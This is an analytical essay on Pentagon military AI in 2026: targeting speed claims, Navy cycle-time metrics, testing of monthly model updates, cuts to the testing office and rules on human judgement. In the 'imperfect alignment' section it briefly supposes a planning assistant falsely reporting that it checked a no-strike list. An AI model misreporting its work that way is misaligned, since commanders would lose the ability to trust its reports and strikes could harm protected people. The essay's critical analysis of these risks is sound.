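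General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic," meaning that they appeared once aircraft were already in the air (Department of War, *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready*, 2026). These 4,000, or about 105 a day, are the best public evidence of a fast engagement loop, because staff could not have planned strikes on them weeks earlier. Saving a few minutes probably mattered much less for the other 9,000.

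In written testimony to Congress in May, Stanley said that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen "from weeks to hours". Both claims can be true, because a process that lasts hours may contain a step that lasts seconds, but a legislator would need to know where in the process each measurement started and ended.

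The comparisons with earlier wars also conflict. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said the attack was nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If forces without Maven managed about half as much in 2003, the software cannot have raised the possible number of strikes tenfold, though it may have raised each analyst's output by that much.

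Officials have also credited different software for the same strikes. Terrill reports that defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that Stanley, in a sworn statement, credited Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with a role in striking 2,000 targets in 96 hours. He made the statement to help block a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data centres, so he had a reason to stress how much the Pentagon needed Grok. Several models may well have contributed, but nobody has shown how many targets US forces would have struck without them.

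### Ammunition and accuracy

Stanley has pointed to supply as the next problem. Harper reports that in September he asked whether the department's logistics could sustain a war at this pace for months or years, and said the department was not good at linking supply data to plans for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days. If each target takes one weapon, as in the first 96 hours, a 180-day war at the campaign's average pace would use more than 61,000 weapons. The Army still tracks its ammunition in nine separate older systems, and units often base their forecasts on past habits, according to Military Times' *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (2026). A Palantir subsidiary has a year to build the replacement, which could help commanders learn sooner that weapons were running out.

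Computing power is another limit. Defence users were consuming 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a day around the time of the war, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. Mazol said the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, so it needs secure ones of its own.

The Pentagon has published far less about accuracy. Stanley told Congress that AI can sift data faster "and often more accurately, than any analyst alone", but gave no error rate. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour, also without giving data. The number of targets struck doesn't measure accuracy, because it includes strikes on the wrong building.

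It would be more useful to know how many of the software's proposals staff rejected and how often it labelled objects correctly. Checking the labels after a strike would require someone who does not rely on Maven, because Maven also helps to assess damage. If it mistook a warehouse for a command post, its records may later list a destroyed command post.

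## Measuring how fast the loop runs

Stanley did not say what start and end points lay behind the times in his targeting claims, but the Navy strategy gives them, at least in outline, for its main measure, Mean Time to Effect (MTTE). The Decoder describes MTTE as the average time from the capture of new data to a concrete military response or adaptation. This is more useful than the number of AI projects launched, since a project can launch without changing anything aboard a ship.

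However, the published accounts of the strategy do not specify when timing starts, what counts as an effect, or which cycles go into the average.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Suppose a radar first records an unfamiliar drone in March, and the recording sits on a drive until an engineer opens it in September. Taken literally, the Navy's definition counts from March. An office under pressure to report a good figure would rather count from September, which would leave out the six-month delay that most needs fixing.

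The literal reading is the right one, but under it the clock never starts for data that crews record over. If the Navy begins to save more of its recordings, the average will include slow cycles that used to go uncounted, and MTTE may rise even as the fleet learns more. An auditor who sees a rise in the first year should check how much more data the ships kept.

The end of the loop is just as poorly defined. If the first of 30 ships installs a radar update on day 10 and the last on day 45, the Navy could justify reporting either 10 or 45 days. A sensible rule would be to stop the clock when half the units that need the change are using it. A new tactic would then count once crews practise it, rather than when headquarters publishes it.

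The Navy's Data and AI Adaptation Team will choose the priority cycles together with "functional communities" and report on their performance starting this quarter, MeriTalk reports. The team can't time every cycle, but it should publish its list before the results come in so that it can't pick only the cycles that went well. It should also report the engagement and adaptation loops separately.

Fanelli told GovCIO Media & Research that the Navy can measure its improvements against a previous baseline. The Navy does not appear to have published a baseline for MTTE, so the team's first report may only be able to establish one.

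### What software engineers measure

Software companies have worked on a similar problem for over a decade. The best-known measures come from DORA, a Google research programme on how teams deliver software, and four of them are relevant here.

| Measure | What it counts | Nearest thing in the Navy's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from a programmer submitting a change to customers using it | Mostly the last stage, testing and employment |
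| Change fail rate | Share of releases that need immediate repair or withdrawal | Updates that crews have to remove |
| Time to restore | Time to recover after a release breaks something | Time to get the last working version back |
| Rework rate | Share of releases that teams make only because of a failure in use | Emergency fixes |

Change lead time is the closest measure to MTTE but covers much less. As LeadDev explains, it starts when a programmer commits code. By then the Navy would already have collected, moved and classified its data and written the software. A contractor could therefore truthfully promise the Navy a one-day lead time even if the whole loop took ten days. There is also confusion about where lead time starts, which DORA (2025) listed among the highlights of its users' discussions that year.

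DORA has also had to revise its measures. It explains that it narrowed time to restore to cover only failures caused by a change. The measure would count a radar that stops working after an update, but not one that lightning knocks out. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), DORA then moved time to restore from its stability measures to its speed measures in 2024, because change failure rate did not rise and fall with the other measures. A navy that tracked only how fast it updates and how fast it recovers would therefore be measuring only speed, and would need a separate count of failures.

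It is disputed whether speed reduces reliability. IBM, summarising DORA's research, writes that teams can have both. There is good reason to believe this for ordinary software, because small, frequent changes are easier to check and undo. But AI seems to weaken the link. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) describes a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in which AI use was associated with faster but less stable delivery. Survey answers can't show that AI caused either.

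Powell and Schmitt (2026) instead used records of more than 28 million automated build and test runs in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*. Average throughput rose 59%, but almost all of the gain went to the top teams, and fewer teams turned their extra code into software that reached customers. Their employer, CircleCI, sells tools for that last step, so it benefits from the finding. Still, the pattern fits the Navy's situation, where writing radar updates faster helps little if the updates then wait for approval.

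### An invented example, stage by stage

In this invented example, a ship records a new kind of drone, and the five stages take 2 hours for collection, 96 for transport, 48 for classification and access, 72 for development, and 22 for testing and employment. The total is 240 hours, or ten days. The Navy has money for one improvement.

| Improvement | Hours saved | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Halve development, from 72 hours to 36 | 36 | 204 |
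| Cut classification from 48 hours to 1 | 47 | 193 |
| Cut transport from 96 hours to 6 | 90 | 150 |
| All three | 173 | 67 |

The second improvement gives the largest speedup, making classification 48 times faster, but it saves about half as many hours as the third. Even an AI model that wrote the new radar software instantly would save only 72 hours, less than the better link saves. Shortening the longest stage can save the most time. Once the Navy has made all three improvements, development is the longest stage at 36 hours, and a faster model becomes the best purchase.

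The same arithmetic applies to claims about single tasks. According to The Decoder, a Navy AI program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, which is 960 times faster. If the plan also had to wait three days for a signature, the whole process would shrink from 232 hours to about 72, making it roughly three times faster. That would still be a large gain, and the wait for a signature would be the next delay to reduce.

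Adding up the stage times gives the loop's total time only if each stage starts after the previous one ends. If the ship sends a short clip by satellite and engineers start on it while a courier carries the full recording, the stages overlap and the sum overstates the total. Splitting each stage into work and waiting also helps. A 48-hour classification stage may consist of one hour of reading and 47 hours in a queue, in which case a second reviewer might shorten it as much as an AI system would.

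### Averages and unfinished cycles

MTTE is a mean, so a few slow cycles can raise it a lot. If nine cycles take 2 days each and the tenth takes 60, the mean is 7.8 days, but the median (the middle value when the cycles are ordered by length) is 2 days.

The mean and median also respond to different improvements. If the Navy cuts the slow cycle from 60 days to 30, the mean falls to 4.8 days and the median stays at 2. If it instead cuts the nine quick cycles to a day each, the median halves, but the mean only drops to 6.9. An official who reported only the median could keep ignoring the slow cycle, which may well be the most important one. For example, the quick cycles could be small changes to settings, while the slow one could be the only response to a new missile.

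An average of cycle times leaves out any cycle that has not finished. Suppose that by day 30 a team has finished nine quick cycles, with a mean of 2 days, while a difficult tenth is still open. The team would report a mean of 2 days, so the loop looks fastest while the hardest problem is unsolved. The remedy is to report how many cycles are open and how old each one is.

### The cost of a change that fails

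A short cycle saves less time if its product often has to be redone. Let T be the time for one full attempt and p the share of attempts that fail and have to be restarted from the beginning. If attempts fail independently, the average number of attempts is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p), so the expected time to a working change is T/(1 − p).

With the invented 240-hour cycle and a failure share of 20%, the expected time to a working change is 240/0.8, or 300 hours. If the Navy skips some testing and cuts the cycle to 180 hours, but half the changes then fail, the expected time rises to 180/0.5, or 360 hours. The shorter cycle saves time only if fewer than 40% of changes fail.

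Both assumptions can be wrong. Often only development and testing need repeating, because the data is already ashore. In the example those two stages take 94 hours, so a 20% failure share would add about 24 hours on average instead of 60. The delay can also be longer than estimated, because attempts are rarely independent. If engineers have misunderstood how the drone flies, their second attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

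The formula also assumes that crews notice a failure immediately. If they need a week to realise that an update does not work, each failure adds another 168 hours. The slower process then takes 342 hours on average and the faster one 528. During that week the ships also rely on a radar that may miss the drone, and measuring time does not capture that danger.

Whether MTTE would reflect any of this depends on what counts as an effect. If the clock stops when the update reaches the ship, the Navy would record 180 hours for the worse process and 240 for the better one, and would choose the worse one. If the clock stops when the update works, the Navy would record 360 hours for the worse process and 300 for the better one.

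### What a velocity target rewards

In the Department of War's January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth told officials to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". The memorandum calls for metrics of "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" for the seven Pace-Setting Projects, and metrics of usage and mission impact for the effort as a whole. It also requires the CDAO to rank a longer list of AI projects by "speed and impact". It includes no measure of errors, failed updates or rework.

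Over 30 days (720 hours), the first of the two invented processes, which takes 180 hours, delivers four updates, of which two work on average. The second, which takes 240 hours, delivers three, of which 2.4 work. An official who ranks teams by deployment velocity would put the first team on top, even though it delivers fewer working updates. Later funding depends mainly on the usage and impact metrics, so only a good measure of impact would correct the mistake.

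"Mission impact" could be that measure, if the CDAO defines it to include failures. But officials tend to report what they can count, and speed and usage are much easier to count. Stanley told Congress in May that GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents. He also said that over 30,000 people had received training, about one user in forty. His written statement included no deployment velocity or cycle time for any of the seven projects, and no count of failures.

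People also change their behaviour once a number becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Why Your DORA Metrics Are Lying to You*, a software company's blog post, describes how engineers with a target for release frequency find ways to hit it without improving delivery. An MTTE target would invite similar tricks. In the ten-cycle example, adding ten more easy cycles of 2 days each would cut the mean from 7.8 days to 4.9 without making any cycle faster. A team could also split one update into five, start timing late, or close a difficult cycle and open a new one under another name.

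None of these tricks requires anyone to lie, so rules against false reporting would not stop them. Better safeguards would be to take the start time automatically from the sensor's timestamp, fix the list of cycles in advance, and have someone outside the team check a random sample.

### Comparing speed with an enemy's

Domino, the company behind the Navy's mine-hunting software, says the aim is for the Navy to keep its MTTE below its adversaries'. The Navy can time its own loop, but China will not publish how long its loop takes.

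The Navy can get around part of this problem by recording how long each change keeps working before the enemy finds an answer. If a new radio setting defeats jamming for 168 hours, then the enemy's loop took about 168 hours, whatever happened inside it. With the invented 240-hour cycle and one change per cycle, the Navy would have a working setting 70% of the time. The better transport link alone would cut the cycle to 150 hours and eliminate the time without a working setting.

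This measure has weaknesses too. An enemy that has found an answer may hide it and save it for an important day. In peacetime there is usually no enemy to observe, so a Navy team would have to play the adversary, and it may be quicker or slower than the real one. A change may also stop working because the weather or location is different. Still, even a rough estimate would be more useful than a comparison with Wagner's unverified 24 hours for Ukraine, because the estimate would come from the Navy's own equipment.

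### Six years without a measure of progress

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which began in 2019, is the Pentagon's concept for connecting sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and with allies. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that the department still had no framework to guide its investments or track progress towards its goals. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their own projects contributed. The department had asked for more than $1.4 billion for the effort in fiscal 2025.

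Progress on CJADC2 was hard to measure partly because officials had described it as having no single defined end state. That description is reasonable for an ability that should keep improving, but it means nobody can say how far along the work is.

According to GAO, Central Command reported a tenfold increase in the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours after adopting techniques from one series of experiments. The 18th Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in support of one operation, and officials thought AI could raise this to 5,000. The corps also said it had made 62 software updates in ten months, which it called a "600 percent improvement in software efficiency".

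The 62 updates are the most useful of these numbers because they show how fast the adaptation loop ran, at about one change every five days. But the officials' figures don't include how many updates had to be redone or how many targets were wrong.

The Pentagon only partly agreed with GAO's recommendation to build a framework, arguing that its existing process for managing groups of related programmes would meet the need once it matured. GAO accepted that this could largely work, but wanted the process to include clear guidance and a way to track progress. In February 2026, GAO still listed all three recommendations as open. The Pentagon then asked for more than $2 billion in fiscal 2027 to move beyond "fragmented" deployments, DefenseScoop reported.

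A later audit found a similar gap in one of the Army's programmes. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), published in August, covers Next Generation Command and Control, which the Army tentatively hopes to give to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. The Army had identified about $3.3 billion in costs through fiscal 2026, but it had no detailed schedule of which units would get the system each year and no estimate of its total lifetime cost. The department agreed to fix both.

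A schedule and a cost estimate would show whether the system is delivered, but not whether it makes a division faster. The Army's testers write detailed reports on their trials. One report found the network resilient in a trial in early 2026, but the testers had not stressed it to its full capacity, so any cycle time from that trial would be a best case.

### A small set of measures

The Navy could fix most of these problems with six numbers, which it would report together.

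| Measure | How to count it | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a working change | From the sensor's timestamp until half the units that need the change use it successfully; give the median and the slowest tenth | Slow cycles behind a good average |
| Stage times | Hours of work and hours of waiting in each of the five stages | Money going to the wrong stage |
| Open cycles | Number and age of cycles with no effect yet | Hard problems that drop out of the average |
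| Failure share | Share of changes that crews withdraw or engineers redo within 60 days | Speed gained by skipping checks |
| Recovery time | From the first sign of a bad update to the last working version back in use | Ships stuck with a faulty update |
| Useful life | Days until the enemy, or a team playing the enemy, defeats the change | A loop too slow to matter |

If the Navy can manage only two of these, it should choose the first and the fourth, because either one is easy to improve at the other's expense. The 60-day limit is arbitrary, and a missile defence update that crews rarely use may need much longer. Measuring the failure share also requires someone to monitor the system after it enters service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes GAO's survey of ten officials building AI tools and weapons for the Pentagon.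 Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use.

Publishing exact times could help an enemy plan, so the Navy might give them to congressional committees in secret and publish only the percentage change from a fixed baseline. It should publish the change in the failure share in the same way.

The engagement loop needs to be measured separately, by the time from detection to decision and the share of the software's target labels that are wrong. The time can come from the system's logs, but finding the error rate requires testing the software on cases where the right answer is already known.

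## Testing models that change every month

The Pentagon normally tests a weapon in two rounds. First, the contractor and the programme office check that it meets its specification. Then ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions while one of the services' test agencies collects the results. For major programmes, an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the second round and reports to Congress. Software also needs an authorization to operate (ATO), which covers its security but not the accuracy of its answers. The design changes slowly after testing, so one good set of tests stays useful for years.

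The supplier of a commercial language model may replace it every few months, and a new version can be better at one task and worse at another. Testers also lack a single specification to test against, because the same model may summarise maintenance logs and rank targets. Kane and Chaudhry call the older approach to testing "test now, deploy forever" and consider it obsolete for such models. They note that in May 2026 the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of frontier models on its most secret networks. If each supplier released four versions a year, testers would face a new one about every 11 days.

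### The rules of 2026

In his January memorandum, Hegseth made the 30-day deadline for fielding new commercial models "a primary procurement criterion". He gave that status to only one other criterion, objectivity (freedom from ideological tuning), and did not include error rates. He also listed test and evaluation, along with authorizations to operate (ATOs), among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. To help remove them, the monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute.

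The law requires operational and live-fire tests for major weapons, so the Board cannot waive those. But a planning assistant is not a major weapon, and most of the rules on testing one are probably departmental policy rather than law. The Department of the Air Force promises to meet its legal obligations and lists laws on matters such as technology spending, privacy, information security and records. The list is not exhaustive, but none of the laws on it concerns whether a system works in combat. The department sensibly wants testing to be continuous and in proportion to the risk of the mission. It also wants testers to gather "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist", but does not define "sufficient". The Pentagon does not appear to have published what the Board has waived, so outsiders cannot tell whether any useful test has been dropped.

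President Trump added a demand for assurance on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the memorandum defines each term. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions. A robust one keeps up its performance as circumstances vary, including outside its intended use. A radar model that recognises drones in clear weather may be reliable, but testers have to try it in rain, clutter and jamming to find out whether it is robust.

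Kane and Chaudhry object that NSPM-11 makes no office responsible for assurance, provides no money for it, and still requires new models within a month. They are partly right. Trump ordered the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October. He also asked for a plan for an AI test range. But he did not say who must test each new model, and the range depends on Congress funding it. The one-month deadline comes from Hegseth's memorandum, not the published text of NSPM-11.

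The public record suggests the 30-day pace is hard to reach. The Pentagon announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). It went live on 31 August, 203 days later (MeriTalk, *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*). This is not a strict test of the rule, because bringing in a new supplier takes more contract and security work than updating a model already on the platform. The Pentagon has not said how much of the delay testing caused.

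### Faster approval and a better rule

Reform of the ATO has produced more visible activity. The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which is meant to speed up the accreditation of vendors' software, went live on 23 October, and the Army plans to add frontier models to its security testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). The Pentagon is also trying out AI agents on the compliance paperwork (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Both could save a lot of time without weakening the checks, as long as someone still reads the results. But a program that passes a security check can still make errors, such as mistaking a fishing boat for a missile craft.

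A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September does more to address accuracy. It covers software in general and requires each component to assess the risks of each AI use, verify before deployment that performance benchmarks are good enough, and keep monitoring them in operation. Teams must also record the models, versions and important datasets they use to generate or test software. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a person must approve any AI-written change to security or safety functions, and that developers stay accountable for the code. Each component decides what counts as good enough, but a legislator can at least ask for the benchmark and the score.

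### The risks of "imperfect alignment"

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word to mean how well a system pursues the goals its makers and users intend. A badly aligned planning assistant might, for example, report that it has checked a no-strike list when it has not. In ordinary office language, alignment means that offices and plans agree with each other.

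The office meaning has some support in the text. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth uses "aligned" and "aligns" for agreement with the government's AI plan and with his own directives, and the sentence appears in a paragraph about cycle times that does not discuss how models behave. The Decoder took the sentence to be about AI systems, which is also a natural reading in an AI strategy. The ambiguity matters because a programme manager could cite the sentence to skip either a coordination meeting or a safety test.

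The best argument for the sentence is that delay also does harm, which nobody investigates. Suppose the current model mislabels 2% of objects, a new one mislabels 1%, and a headquarters processes 500 labels a day. Each 30-day delay then produces 150 extra wrong labels. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the policy, agree that removing many non-statutory barriers was long overdue. When a new model is used to draft letters or search manuals, its mistakes are usually easy to correct.

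If the new model mislabels 4% of images, releasing it at once adds 300 wrong labels in the first month. Only a test can show whether it does. About 1,100 images with known answers would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 2% and 4%, if each image is an independent trial. Once a team has collected the images, the model can probably label them in hours. Building the first set of images and waiting for approvals take longer, so an office that already has a set can often test a new model properly within 30 days.

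The sentence is also too general. It applies the same trade-off between speed and error to a travel form and a target list, though a mistake in the target list can do far more harm. Hurrying can also slow adoption. Kane and Chaudhry argue that when nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it. Other operators may trust it too much, which is a separate problem for people making fast decisions.

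The Navy repeated the sentence in its July strategy, about a month after Trump asked for steerable and controllable systems. GovCIO Media & Research quotes it next to a call for a "wartime footing". DefenseScoop reports that the AI War Council's advance approvals for wartime are also meant to cover "AI deployment authorities". Agreeing in peacetime on which checks to drop in a war is better than improvising. But if the Navy already weighs risks as though it were at war, it gives up the main advantage of peace, which is time to test systems before lives depend on the results.

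### How many clean trials are enough

Testers can calculate how many trials a reliability claim needs. Suppose a model fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n trials succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time at 100 trials a day |
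|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | Less than a day |
| 300 | 1% | 3 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 300 days |

At the rate of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour that Whitworth gave for Maven, a 0.1% failure rate would mean one bad recommendation every hour. Showing that a model meets even that standard takes 3,000 trials for one task and one version, which at 100 trials a day would fill all 30 days of Hegseth's timetable. Testers can run far more than 100 a day when a computer can mark the answers, but if a specialist has to spend five minutes judging each one, 3,000 trials take 250 hours.

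The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, so a good model can fail the test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and testers then need roughly 475 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

Repeated testing creates the opposite problem, because a model can pass by luck. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the supplier sends 14 monthly versions, none better than the last, the chance that at least one passes is about even. An office that approves a passing version and ignores the earlier failures will mistake luck for improvement. The remedy is to keep every result and require a longer test for any version that follows several failures.

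### Why the field breaks the calculation

The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent. In the field, a day's trials often share the same weather, camera, crew and stretch of coast, so they tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case where all 100 trials on each day have the same result, 30 days give 30 independent trials instead of 3,000, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. The real bound is probably somewhere in between. Ten trials in each of 300 conditions are therefore much more informative than 3,000 on one clear day.

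Testers also learn little from trials about conditions they left out. Babick, a retired naval officer who works for an AI vendor, gives the example of a maintenance model that learned from peacetime sailing and may be dangerously wrong in combat, when crews drive the equipment much harder. An enemy adds to the problem by looking for inputs that fool the model. Once he finds a flight path that makes the radar classify a drone as a bird, he will send every drone along it, and each ship running the same version will make the same mistake. Ordinary trials can't put a limit on that risk, however many the Navy runs. The Navy needs a dedicated team to try to fool the model, and a record of how long it takes them.

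### What is known about reliability

Public figures on military tasks are scarce. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark that measures how often language models invent facts. The models invented facts roughly 27 to 85% of the time on short factual questions, and up to 94% of the time on questions about things that do not exist. These results are old for the field and measure general knowledge. Today's models probably do much better, especially when they can search a set of documents. The wide range still shows buyers that frontier models do not share a single error rate.

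Maven's early accuracy also varied with conditions. Bloomberg reported in 2024, citing figures from the 18th Airborne Corps, that the software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, against 84% for a human, and that its score fell below 30% in snow. An average over all weather would have hidden that drop, which a commander in winter would most need to know about. Maven has changed a great deal since, so these figures don't describe the current system. The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer ones, or error rates for any model on GenAI.mil.

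In March 2026 it did ask industry for the tools to produce them. The project, Mystic Depot, would provide a common test harness that connects to any supplier's model, along with benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, the benchmarks should be hard to game and break each mission into measurable tasks. The system should also test whether a person working with the model does better than either alone. This design is right and would make testing within 30 days much more realistic. But proposals were due on 24 March, more than two months after Hegseth ordered the faster deliveries.

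A former chief AI officer of the NGA argues in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that the greatest risk is the lack of such a framework, and that officials should judge each model by its intended use. The former officer writes that the kind of error that is a nuisance in an office, such as an invented legal citation, can be lethal in a war zone.

### The office that checks the tests

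On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop all work not required by law and cut its civilian staff to 30. He said the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of the best systems, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. That article gives 82 civilians, while Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126. The tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the cuts and show 45, about half, by January 2026. The cyber team has nine of its ten posts back, but the naval team has eight of 15 and the land team five of 19.

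The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight. More worrying, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes in February 2026, and the department wants to expand this kind of work. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services might use the fast track to avoid some operational and live-fire tests, and that their office now handled programmes outside its expertise. GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but reported no case of this happening.

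Hegseth defended the wider policy in November 2025, saying the department meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". That argument holds when troops get something useful sooner and can report its faults, but not when a fault appears only in combat, for example when the enemy first uses a jammer it has kept in reserve. GAO's interviewees named electronic warfare as one of the areas where the office had lost expertise.

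DOT&E has also taken its annual reports off the public internet, including ones that had been there for years. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build a detailed profile of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that the reports help ensure critical faults get fixed. The worry about AI is reasonable, since software can piece together a secret from many harmless facts. But removing old reports does little against an adversary who saved copies, and for new reports, the secrecy gained by publishing a shorter version would outweigh the loss of oversight.

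DOT&E could check the method used to test monthly updates by approving the test sets, rerunning a random sample and making sure teams report their failures. Even at full strength, it would not have checked every update. In a separate report on test policy, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in planning purchases, test in repeated rounds using digital twins (computer models that match a real system), and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

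### What a team can do in 30 days

A team that wants both speed and evidence should first sort uses by how much harm a mistake could do. The following limits are one possible starting point, and a service could reasonably choose others.

| Use | Before release | First users |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and searching unclassified documents | The stored test set, marked automatically | Everyone, with the old version still available |
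| Maintenance or planning advice | At least 300 clean trials on the main tasks, in varied conditions | One ship or staff for a week |
| Labelling or ranking targets | At least 3,000 clean trials, attempts to fool the model, and a period running silently beside the old one | One headquarters, with no fixed 30-day deadline |

Testers should run each update on the same stored cases as the last one, including every failure that crews have reported, so that an old fault cannot return unnoticed. Some cases must stay hidden from the supplier and change regularly, or the supplier may train the model on them. In the silent period, the new model processes live data but nobody acts on its answers, and staff examine each case where it disagrees with the current model. This catches differences with little effort, but it misses mistakes both models make.

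The 3/n rule also helps set the length of each stage of a release. A fault that appears in 1% of uses has a 95% chance of showing up within 300 uses. If a ship uses the model 100 times a day, one ship reaches 300 uses in three days. A fault in 0.1% of uses would take one ship 30 days to reveal with the same probability, or ten ships three days. These times hold only if the crew notices the fault, so somebody has to check a random sample of answers against another source, including answers that look fine.

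Crews also need to practice rollback, because they may have to switch to the previous version without help from shore. The team should decide in advance what triggers the switch, for example two wrong answers in the daily sample, because an officer under pressure to report progress may otherwise delay it. The supplier must keep old versions available and must not change a model without notice, since earlier test results may not apply to the changed model. NSPM-11 already calls for contract terms against unapproved changes.

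The last safeguard is a crew that can work without the model. Babick suggests that a destroyer's second-in-command should ask which manual process remains if the system fails, whether the watch has trained on it, and whether the crew still has the knowledge or now relies on the tool for it. He points out that satellite navigation eroded the Navy's skill in steering by the stars within a generation, and that the Navy is still trying to recover it. A ship could switch the model off for one watch a week and time the same tasks. If the crew gets slower each month, the captain will know how much the ship would lose when the model fails and can add training before then.

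## Keeping human judgement when decisions come fast

Military crews have to judge their software's proposals, sometimes within minutes. American forces do this under a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, a few provisions of the annual defence act and the law of armed conflict. Of these, only the law of armed conflict clearly covers software that suggests a target for a person to approve.

### What the rules require

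The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them.

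Contrary to what many people believe, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out. The 2023 update did not add such a rule. The Pentagon also has not clearly defined "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes.

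The directive also exempts some weapons from senior review, including those that defend a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack while an operator supervises. A destroyer's captain may therefore let automatic defences fire at incoming drones. This is reasonable because a missile that appears over the horizon may leave the crew a minute or two to respond.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for an overhaul. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public rule.

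The defence act for fiscal 2026, passed in December 2025, adds little on who may authorise force. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists many duties on AI security, testing and governance, but no general requirement that a person approve an attack. Section 1654, one of two other sections that come closer, reserves targeting and launch decisions in missile defence to federal employees and the armed forces. According to Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Congress seems to have been responding to companies that wanted to sell missile defence as a subscription. The section keeps contractors out of the decision, but a sailor who switches on an automatic mode would probably meet its requirement.

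*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws, requires the Secretary to tell Congress within 30 days about any waiver of Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Systems that the directive exempts or does not cover need no waiver, so the section does not require the Secretary to tell Congress about them.

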